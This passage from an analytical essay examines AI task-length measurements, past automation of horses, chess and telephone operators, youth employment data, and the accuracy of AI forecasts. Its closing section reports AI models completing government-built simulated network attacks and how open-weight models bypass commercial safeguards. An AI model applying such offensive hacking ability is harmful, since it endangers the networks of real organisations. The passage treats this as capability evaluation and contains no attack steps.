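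Current horizons are also uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and the horizon of a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is well above that. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, and according to Newsroom America, the November update added much longer ones. Cotra points out that researchers often have to estimate how long such tasks take people. The measured human times have problems too. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, which is only about half a doubling, or less than two months of progress.

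The next table uses both curves to show what the slopes mean in practice. The software columns start from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 and use a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The text columns use Mertens and colleagues' estimates for the best models at the same date.

| Length of task for a person | Text, August 2025 | Text, a year later | Software, August 2025 | Software, a year later |
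|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 77% | 83% | 91% | 99% |
| 1½ hours | 71% | 79% | 59% | 91% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 40 hours | 62% | 71% | 8% | 38% |

Within a year, AI's success rate on eight-hour software tasks would rise from one in four to nearly three in four. On text tasks of any length, it would rise by at most about nine percentage points. Over a four-month model generation, the largest possible gain is about 17 points on software and 3 on text. Neither is close to a jump from always failing to always succeeding, although the one-year change on eight-hour software tasks would feel sudden to the people who do them.

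### A shallow slope can still mean fast change

How quickly AI gets better at a given task depends on how fast its odds of success grow. The shallow MIT slope doesn't imply that automation will be slow, because it only measures how differently AI does on short and long tasks. In the MIT data, the odds for the best models grew about 1.5-fold a year. On METR's slope and at the recent doubling time, they grow more than sevenfold a year.

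If the odds of success on text tasks also grew sevenfold, the shallow slope would make the change more abrupt for the workforce as a whole. Success rates on tasks of almost every length would rise from 10% to 90% in the same two years or so, and workers could not delay automation by moving to longer tasks. With a steep slope, the automation of day-long tasks gives some warning to people who do week-long ones. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that a fast-rising tide could have large effects on the labor market.

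A shallow slope also makes the time horizon misleading. The horizon on the MIT tasks doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's, even though success rates rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. When a curve is nearly flat, raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 60% to much longer tasks. METR considers the time horizon meaningless if the slope for most models is below 0.25 per doubling, and the MIT slope is about a third of that. Mertens and colleagues also prefer to measure progress by success rates.

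They project that by 2030 the best models will complete most of the sampled tasks with 88–97% success at the lowest acceptable standard and 78–91% at better than an average worker's quality. They call these upper bounds because limits on computing power or algorithms may slow progress. But progress on software has sped up since most of the models they tested came out, so the projection could also be too low. If the odds of success on text tasks now grow at twice the measured rate, success would rise from 10% to 90% in a little over five years instead of nearly eleven.

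### Sudden changes inside a smooth average

As with benchmark scores, the steady rise in the MIT averages could hide individual tasks that AI suddenly becomes able to do, and the change would be abrupt for the people who do those tasks.

METR's repeated runs allow a rough estimate of how much faster success rates rise on individual tasks than on average. METR runs an agent six times on each task, and on about two-thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the difficulty of tasks of the same length follows a bell curve, it must vary widely to produce that split. The success rate on an individual task would then rise from 10% to 90% about three times as fast as the average does. For software, that means eight or nine months, or about two model generations, instead of 26 months. Even so, most tasks would still pass through a period in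 which AI sometimes succeeds.

The MIT study can't show how often individual text tasks flip, because each example had answers from only five of the 41 models. If the same factor of three applied, a text task would take about three and a half years to go from 10% to 90%.

Many answers fell between success and failure. At most a tenth scored below 4, so at least 30% were in the range that means "useful with edits". For workers, the change may therefore begin with correcting AI drafts, well before AI can do the task alone. The success rate also depends on the employer's standards, since it is 60% for a firm that wants something usable and 27% for one that wants better than average work.

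### Why length mattered so little

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, which could make its curve steeper, but removing the shortest tasks from Kwa's data reduced the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase. Graders may also have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve. To turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27, however, their estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which seems implausible. Combining data from different models could also flatten the curve, but the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper than the combined one.

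They think a more likely explanation is that METR's tasks have definite right answers, such as finding a particular bug, while the text tasks often allow many good ones. In their model, the slope depends on how quickly the number of steps that must all go right grows as tasks get longer. METR gives a similar explanation for tests of video understanding, where a question about an hour-long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

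But the type of work can't explain the whole difference. In the MIT study, the slope for computing and mathematical jobs was 0.29 per tenfold increase, almost the same as for all jobs, while METR's average on software is about 2 on that scale. The difference probably comes more from what the models had to produce.

Every MIT example fitted into a short brief and a 700-word answer, however long the job normally takes. Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to collect measurements, test three designs and recommend one. If the brief contains the measurements and asks only for a recommendation, it leaves out most of the engineer's work, and the task may be no harder for a model than one that takes a person two hours.

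Mertens and colleagues reply that a word limit should hurt models most on long tasks, which would make the slope steeper, and that 84% of the answers were under 600 words. This shows that the models had enough room for their answers, but not that the examples kept the parts that make long jobs hard. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they left out tasks in which people have to open and edit files or go back and forth with coworkers.

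Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both. Messiness may therefore delay automation without making it more gradual.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. GPT-4 removed over a third of the O*NET list before the study began, and GPT-5 then kept only examples that a language model could complete in text. The success rate near 60% therefore applies to work already suited to AI. The screening could also hide crashing waves if they occur mainly when AI first becomes able to do tasks that GPT-4, a 2023 model, screened out as unsuitable. Mertens and colleagues say they don't claim rapid automation across all human work.

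Inconsistent grading could make progress look slower than it was. Judging by the totals, nearly every example had only one grader, so it's hard to tell how often two workers would have agreed. Suppose 30% of the grades were no better than a coin toss. A rise in the true success rate from 10% to 90% would then look like a rise from 22% to 78%, and both the slope and the yearly gain would look about 40% smaller than they are. Correcting for this would shorten the climb from 10.7 years to about six, but the slope would still be much less steep than METR's.

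### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

The MIT graders judged only AI answers, so nobody knows how many human answers they would have accepted. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing models' work with people's. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP.

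By October 2025, the best models were approaching the professionals in quality, and their scores had been rising roughly in a straight line. That fits gradual improvement better than a sudden jump, although the middle of an S-shaped curve also looks straight. Models did better when they reasoned for longer, had more background information or worked with better supporting software. A firm that used an old model well might therefore have achieved some of a new model's gains earlier.

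Patwardhan and colleagues also found that an expert overseeing the model could potentially work faster and more cheaply than an expert alone. The saving depends mainly on how much of the work the expert still does. If the expert checks every attempt and redoes the failures, as in the earlier $100 example, each extra percentage point of acceptable work saves 1% of the expert's fee. As quality rises at a steady rate, the cost therefore falls at a steady rate, until the firm feels safe enough to stop reviewing.

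### Whole projects

AI has done far worse when it has to deliver a whole project. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed, and people compared the results with the freelancers' work. The best agent produced acceptable work on six projects (2.5%). This was in October 2025, about when the best models in the MIT study were producing usable answers to 70% of its 90-minute tasks.

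Most of that difference presumably comes from the tasks and the standard of success. A freelance project can fail because one file won't open or one part of the brief is missing, even if the rest is good. The MIT graders could give a 5 to a good answer with a gap in it, but a client who needs the finished product may have no use for such an answer.

A score this low is also weak evidence of how soon AI will be able to do the work, because progress from there could be fast or slow. If the odds of success on these projects grew as fast as on METR's software tasks, the score would rise from 2.5% to 16% after one year, 58% after two and 91% after three. If they grew as slowly as on the MIT text tasks, it would reach only 8% after three years. The first year or so of results should be enough to distinguish the two rates, while freelancers would still have most of the work. Both projections assume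 steady growth in the odds, but a single missing skill, such as checking how a file looks when opened, could hold back many projects until a new release adds it.

Agents have become much more capable since the first results. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week, roughly seventeen times GPT-5's. Even so, the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities were among those that fell short of the group's standard for an employee in Hong's trial.

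An all-or-nothing standard like Epoch AI's could hide a lot of progress. For example, counting the useful AI-designed tests in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues would not have shown that the tests' ratings had risen.

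## Past automation and employment since 2022

A machine can improve steadily for decades and then put people out of work quickly, because little changes for workers until the machine is about as good as they are. In *Horses*, a short essay from December 2025, Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic (not the economist who writes about weak links), argues that machines tend to follow this pattern. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years, he writes, and for the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

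### Horses

US census figures show a slower decline. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, 19 million in 1930, 14 million in 1940, a little under 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1959. Numbers therefore fell by about 60% in the two decades Jones names, and a fall of nearly 90% took four. (These figures leave out horses in towns, where cars and lorries took over earlier.)

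A fall of 60% in twenty years is about 4.5% a year. If a horse works for twenty years, one in twenty dies or retires each year, so owners could have produced the whole decline by breeding almost no replacements. The population fell by roughly 5 or 6 million animals each decade, so the percentage decline grew from about a quarter in the 1920s to about 60% in the 1950s.

Early engines also created work for horses. The number of horses rose severalfold in the nineteenth century as railways spread, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Steam engines were no use for ploughing small fields, however efficient they became, and a different machine, the petrol tractor, eventually replaced the farm horse. Jones is right that we can infer little from a long harmless period about what comes next. But the decline in horses lasted about two of their working lifetimes.

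### Chess

Chess ratings allow a more exact check. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game, where a draw counts as half a point. Jones writes that chess programs gained about 50 points a year. He adds that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% of them ten years later.

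A grandmaster who scores 90% against a program leads it by about 382 rating points, so falling to 10% takes a swing of 763. If programs gain 50 points a year, that takes a little over 15 years, and the grandmaster would still score 34% after ten. Programs would have needed to gain 76 points a year to complete the change in a decade. The starting date is also doubtful, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, though it was a special-purpose machine that ordinary players couldn't buy.

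The Elo formula has the same shape as the curves for test scores, so we can compare rates of improvement. A gain of 50 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33. The odds of success grew about 1.5-fold a year on the text tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, and would grow more than sevenfold a year on METR's software tasks at the recent pace. Computers therefore gained on grandmasters more slowly than language models are improving at either set of tasks. Grandmasters also kept their profession, because audiences pay to watch people play.

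### Questions at Anthropic

Jones's own work changed much faster. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. That December, the company's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, people were asking Jones about 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month.

An 80% fall in six months is about 24% a month, compounded. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes Jones's chart, in which AI answers rise sharply from October 2024 and overtake human answers by early 2025. Human answers decline gradually. Two new versions of Claude came out between December and June, so even this fast change was spread over more than one release.

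Most of Claude's answers can't have replaced human ones. Even if Claude took over 80% of the original 4,000 questions, that would be only 3,200 of the 30,000 it answered. Some of the rest came from a growing staff, and some were probably questions that people wouldn't have bothered a colleague with. The history of horses and railways suggests that such extra demand can protect workers for a while, but it didn't in this case because the new questions also went to Claude.

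Jones's task of answering questions was unusually easy to hand over to AI. The person asking can try the answer at once, little setup is needed, and Anthropic's staff know the tool better than almost anyone. Answering questions was also only part of Jones's job, which he still had. His example is good evidence that a single task can be automated within months, but much weaker evidence of how fast whole jobs can be.

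### Telephone operators

Telephone operators are a better guide than horses to what happens to workers, because horses couldn't retrain. In the early 1900s, operators connected calls by hand, and the work was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that changed over at different times to measure the effect on young women's employment.

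In any one city, the change was abrupt. Once the new exchange was ready, the company switched the lines over, and most of the operators' work was gone the next day. But converting half of the network took twenty years, an average of 2.5% of the network a year. Operators' jobs could therefore have declined gradually nationwide, even though almost all of the losses were sudden locally.

Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation eliminated most of these telephone operator jobs without reducing the overall employment of later cohorts of young women. Growth in other work, including office jobs and lower-paid service jobs, made up for the loss. But women who were already operators were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work than operators in cities that hadn't yet automated.

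So the same event did little harm to people about to enter the labour market but hurt those already in the job. In a 2021 summary, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that local economies can adjust to such shocks fairly quickly and keep absorbing young workers. They say the question matters now because automation often removes the routine, entry-level jobs in which young adults start their careers.

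According to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, a study of AT&T, inventors developed mechanical telephone switching in the 1880s, but the company began to automate only in the late 1910s. The full change took nearly a century from the invention. Operators once made up over half of AT&T's workforce, and much of the business depended on how they worked. Switches also paid for themselves first in large cities. Adoption costs and minimum scale, which also slowed computer vision, therefore delayed automation at AT&T, so there were about thirty years of warning before large-scale use began.

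AI may give workers less time to adjust. AT&T had to build new equipment in every exchange, whereas a new model is available in every city the day it is released. The telephone switch also replaced only one occupation, while office work could still grow. A language model can do parts of many office jobs at once, so displaced workers may find similar jobs shrinking too. If so, the reassuring result for later cohorts may not apply to AI.

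### Freelancers and translators

Freelance markets should show the effects of AI sooner than payrolls, because a client can stop commissioning work without dismissing anyone. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), compared freelancers in more and less affected occupations on a large online platform. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, freelancers in the more affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, and good past ratings didn't protect them from these losses.

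Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found a larger change in demand. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, clients posted 21% fewer writing and coding jobs, relative to jobs that need manual skills. The jobs that remained were more complex and better paid. This decline was fast compared with the replacement of horses or telephone operators, but it was far from eliminating a whole type of work.

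In *AI and Jobs* (2023), Qiao, Rui and Xiong model every occupation as having a tipping point. Improvements in AI make workers more productive and better off until AI reaches that point, after which it competes with them and each further improvement leaves them worse off. The researchers argued that AI had already passed this point in translation but not in web development, then checked what happened to both groups on an online labour platform after ChatGPT's release. Translators got fewer jobs and earned less, while web developers gained.

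This is what the model predicts, but two occupations are a weak test. Translators and web developers differ in many ways besides how good AI is at their work, and the researchers didn't estimate where the tipping point lies. Demirci and colleagues also found that coding posts fell, which seems to conflict with the gains for web developers, though the two studies measured different things.

A tipping point of this kind can be gradual. Suppose clients commission 1,000 translations a year at $100 each and would commission 3,000 if translation were free, with demand rising in a straight line as the price falls. AI does part of each translation at almost no cost, and the price is proportional to the remaining human work.

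| Share of each translation done by AI | Translations a year | Human work, in full translations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 1,500 | 1,125 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 625 |
| 90% | 2,800 | 280 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 0 |

Human work peaks when AI does a quarter of each translation. After that, clients still order more translations, but not enough to make up for the smaller human share in each. If AI's share rose by ten percentage points a year, translators would have as much work after five years as at the start, and none after ten. The decline over the second five years would not be abrupt, but anyone judging by the first two or three years would expect work to keep growing. The same reversal could happen within a year if AI's share rose as fast as it seems to have risen for Jones's questions.

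Translation was changing long before ChatGPT. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared US local labour markets with different levels of Google Translate use. Each additional percentage point of use was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translators' employment. They estimate that employers would have created about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. The effect on translators, often cited as the first occupation harmed by AI, was a gradual loss of growth over 13 years.

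### American payrolls

The most detailed evidence on employees comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up or do, then compared employment in the groups by age.

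They found no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. (Firms that survive for the whole period tend to grow faster than the economy, so these figures are probably a little high.)

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Roughly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs.

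Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. The decline in young people's employment was concentrated in jobs where people use Claude mainly to do tasks for them, with no similar decline in jobs where people use it mainly to help with their own work.

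### Is AI the cause?

Critics objected soon after the first version of the study came out in August 2025. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it has kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs.

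Education is a bigger problem for the claim that AI reduced young people's employment. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment did 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference halves to 9 points. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +3, so it could be zero. AI could still be the cause, since it may have its largest effect on graduate jobs, but something else that hurt young graduates would produce much the same pattern.

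Employment in the two sets of occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the exposed occupations had roughly regained their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the later fall is new. National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August 2026 revision, and say they don't know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

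### How fast did hiring fall?

The gap has grown at a fairly even pace. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025, having widened by about half a percentage point a month since November 2022. Over the next eleven months it widened by about 0.4 points a month. Meanwhile, the time horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the new models suddenly made it uneconomic to employ people for a large block of entry-level work, the effect wasn't visible in payroll data by June 2026.

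However, employment responds slowly even when hiring changes abruptly. Suppose 30% of the young workers in an occupation leave the group each year, by changing jobs or turning 26, and firms normally hire enough to replace them. If firms cut hiring by a third all at once and keep it there, employment is 9% lower after one year, 20% lower after three, and close to a third lower only after many years.

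On the same assumptions, a permanent 17% cut in hiring in November 2022 would explain the 11% fall in employment by June 2026, and 84% of that fall would have happened by July 2025. If employment had fallen in a straight line, the figure would be 74%. The actual figure was about 79%, halfway between the two, so the employment totals don't show whether firms cut back at once or gradually.

Hiring rates would be more informative, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the difference in hiring emerged after 2022. But they report these rates by year, so a fall can't be linked to one model release. The timing is also odd if firms stopped hiring only once AI could do the work, because GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Firms may have cut back because they expected better AI, or because a little help from AI let experienced staff cover the work of juniors. Neither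 explanation would mean that AI had gone from being unable to do a task to doing it cheaply.

### France and Canada

French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) compares hires and departures in occupations that AI affects more and less. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). A language model rated each occupation's tasks, taking account of the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. Translators, interpreters and journalists are among the most exposed.

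Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. That meant about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. The difference between the two groups shrinks with age, as in the American data.

Hiring fell by more than a quarter, but young workers also left their jobs less often. Departures from permanent jobs fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. If the most exposed occupations used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a month, they would now have 72 hires and 77 departures. That is a net loss of five workers a month, compared with 28 if departures had not fallen. It's hard to say which fall came first, because firms have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer people leave, and people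 are less likely to leave when there are fewer vacancies elsewhere.

Bergeaud and colleagues also compared whole firms and found no significant difference in total employment between those that reported using AI intensively and the others. So in France AI may already be changing who gets hired, but it has not visibly reduced the number of people in work.

CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. The study found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations since ChatGPT's release, including among young workers. The hiring rate for those aged 15 to 29 fell from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI might substitute for people. It fell more, from 4% to 3.3%, in jobs with little exposure to AI.

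| Young workers, change from 2022 to 2026 | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29 | −28% | −7.5% |
| France: departures from permanent jobs, ages 21–29 | −23% | −6% |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29 | −6% | −18% |

The Canadian result doesn't necessarily contradict the others, because the studies cover different ages and classify jobs differently. In the Canadian figures, a 16-year-old shop worker and a 25-year-old programmer both count as young workers. Still, the result shows how easily youth hiring can fall for reasons other than AI. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, mentions American tariffs, swings in immigration and rapid population growth.

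Most of the fall in hiring for coding-intensive jobs came before ChatGPT. The hiring rate was above 5% around 2020 and 2021, 2.5% in 2022, and 1.9% in 2026. A comparison that starts in 2022 shows only the last part of this fall, a drop of about a quarter, and so could overstate AI's role. Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. But the Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019. Unemployed people were finding it harder to get these jobs, while the rate at which workers lost or left them remained about the same as in other occupations. That matches the American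 and French pattern, although a comparison that starts in 2019 also includes the effects of the pandemic.

### Jobs that employers never created

When employment falls because employers hire fewer people, the decline can grow large without many layoffs. For someone looking for a first job, a hiring freeze can be as abrupt as a layoff, but it leaves less evidence because there is no redundancy notice or end date. Telephone automation did the most harm to women already working as switchboard operators, and later cohorts were about as likely to work as before. The ADP data so far show the opposite pattern, with experienced workers keeping their jobs while new ones struggle to get hired.

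### Sudden losses inside slow averages

AI could eliminate a single occupation without any of these national studies detecting it. Employment at the ADP firms grew by 6% in 43 months, or about 0.14% a month. If an occupation with 0.1% of all jobs vanished overnight, less than one month's ordinary growth would offset the loss. Even the 11% fall among young workers in exposed jobs reduced total employment by at most 0.6%, because that age group makes up less than a tenth of the workforce in the sample and 57% of it was in exposed jobs.

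Averages over groups of occupations have the same weakness. An 11% fall could mean that every exposed occupation lost 11% of its young workers, or that one in nine lost all of them. The actual pattern is between these two, since about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed fifth employed more young people in June 2026 than in November 2022. The exposure ratings can also hide sudden changes. If a new model unexpectedly automates work that was rated as safe, those job losses count in the comparison group and make the measured effect of AI smaller.

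Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation gives a better test. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, shows ADP's employment figures for two occupations exposed to AI, one of them customer service representatives. Employment fell among young workers but stayed fairly stable or grew among older ones. If an agent could do the whole job for a few dollars, employers would have little reason to keep older workers, who cost more. More likely, AI does some of what beginners used to do, and the rest still needs experience.

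That fits another result from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on practice. Tasks that require experience may be the bottleneck that protects these jobs for now. If a later model could do those tasks, firms might no longer need the experienced workers either, and after several years of stable employment, those workers would have had little warning.

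Comparing monthly hiring figures for individual occupations with the dates of model releases would come closest to detecting an abrupt change as it happened. Total national employment could change little for a long time. If AI eliminated one occupation with 0.1% of all jobs every month, total employment would fall by about 1.2% a year, before counting workers who found new jobs. The workers in each of those occupations would all lose their jobs at once, as telephone operators did when their city's exchange was automated.

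## Forecasts and the warning they gave

Telephone operators had about thirty years of warning. With AI, people rely more on forecasts, and we can now check enough of them against what happened to see how much warning they gave.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 a contest asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI tests over the next four years. One was MATH, the set of competition problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The actual score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, so nearly all the progress they expected over four years happened in less than one. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57% when the actual score was 68%, but slightly overestimated it on a test of how well image software withstands deliberate tampering.

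Nearly all of the error in the MATH forecast came from one model, Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Its results came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If they had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little high. Forecasters did much better after seeing Minerva's results. Predictions made that summer by the contest's organiser and by users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, came close to the score a year later, 69.6%.

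The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
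| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were far too optimistic about green energy, expecting machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually removed, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low forecasts.

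Across all 38 questions with known answers, a simple rule that extended the current trend beat the individual forecasters. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no sign that it beat the rule. However, many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which suit such a rule.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts made one year ahead, on tests where scores were already rising, have been fairly good. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025:

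| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

If the odds of success grew steadily during the year, models reached the forecast score about six months early on Cybench and three months early on OSWorld. Some forecasters had an advantage on FrontierMath because they answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 24%. Epoch AI suspects that the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because people reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

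The largest error was in the forecast of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. An earlier review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic measures. The 2025 forecasters underestimated revenue even though they were unusually confident in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

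In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

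The panel's longer forecast looks worse. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Getting from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings. That is under six months at the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's results, and about nine months at the slower pace that Kwa and colleagues measured up to early 2025. At these rates, the horizon would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. The superforecasters were closer to this trend than the experts, the reverse of 2022.

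Even people who follow the trend closely have guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. She gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. In November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was reported to be roughly that long, a working week.

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the top score on SWE-bench Verified reaching 85% by the end of August 2025, according to a comment on tdo's (2025) post in *tdko's Shortform*. The actual top score was about 75% then and only 80.9% in December. Another reader noted that the scenario's steepest curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos Preview had not quite reached that in May 2026.

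Forecasters have done worst at predicting things AI had never done. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a chance of about 20% that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, had said 40%. He also noted that the prize's rules require a two-year wait after publication, so the official answer will come well after the proof.

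In biosecurity, most of the experts the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed didn't expect AI to cross a critical threshold until 2030. When the institute published their forecasts in July 2025, it reported that AI had already crossed the threshold early that year.

### Warning time for a single task

Three dates are enough to work out the warning time for one task: when AI first does part of it in a public test, when AI first does all of it reliably, and when an AI that can do it is cheap and widely available. Warning time runs from the first date to the last.

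AISI's The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By March 2026, AISI had published results for seven models, none of which had finished it. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in April. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which is not quite reliable, though an attacker who fails can try again.

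Safeguards normally stop commercial models from doing such work, so the ability becomes widely available to attackers when open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, acquire it. AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At that lag, an open-weight model would finish The Last Ones between August and November 2026, giving a warning time of 5 to 8 months. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

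There was less public warning before GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every completed run. AISI had spent five months building the network. Constantin quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The earliest specific sign came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

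GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so with the same lag, open-weight models would have this ability between January and April 2027. That is five to eight months after OpenAI's notice, but only one to five months after AISI published its result on 1 December.

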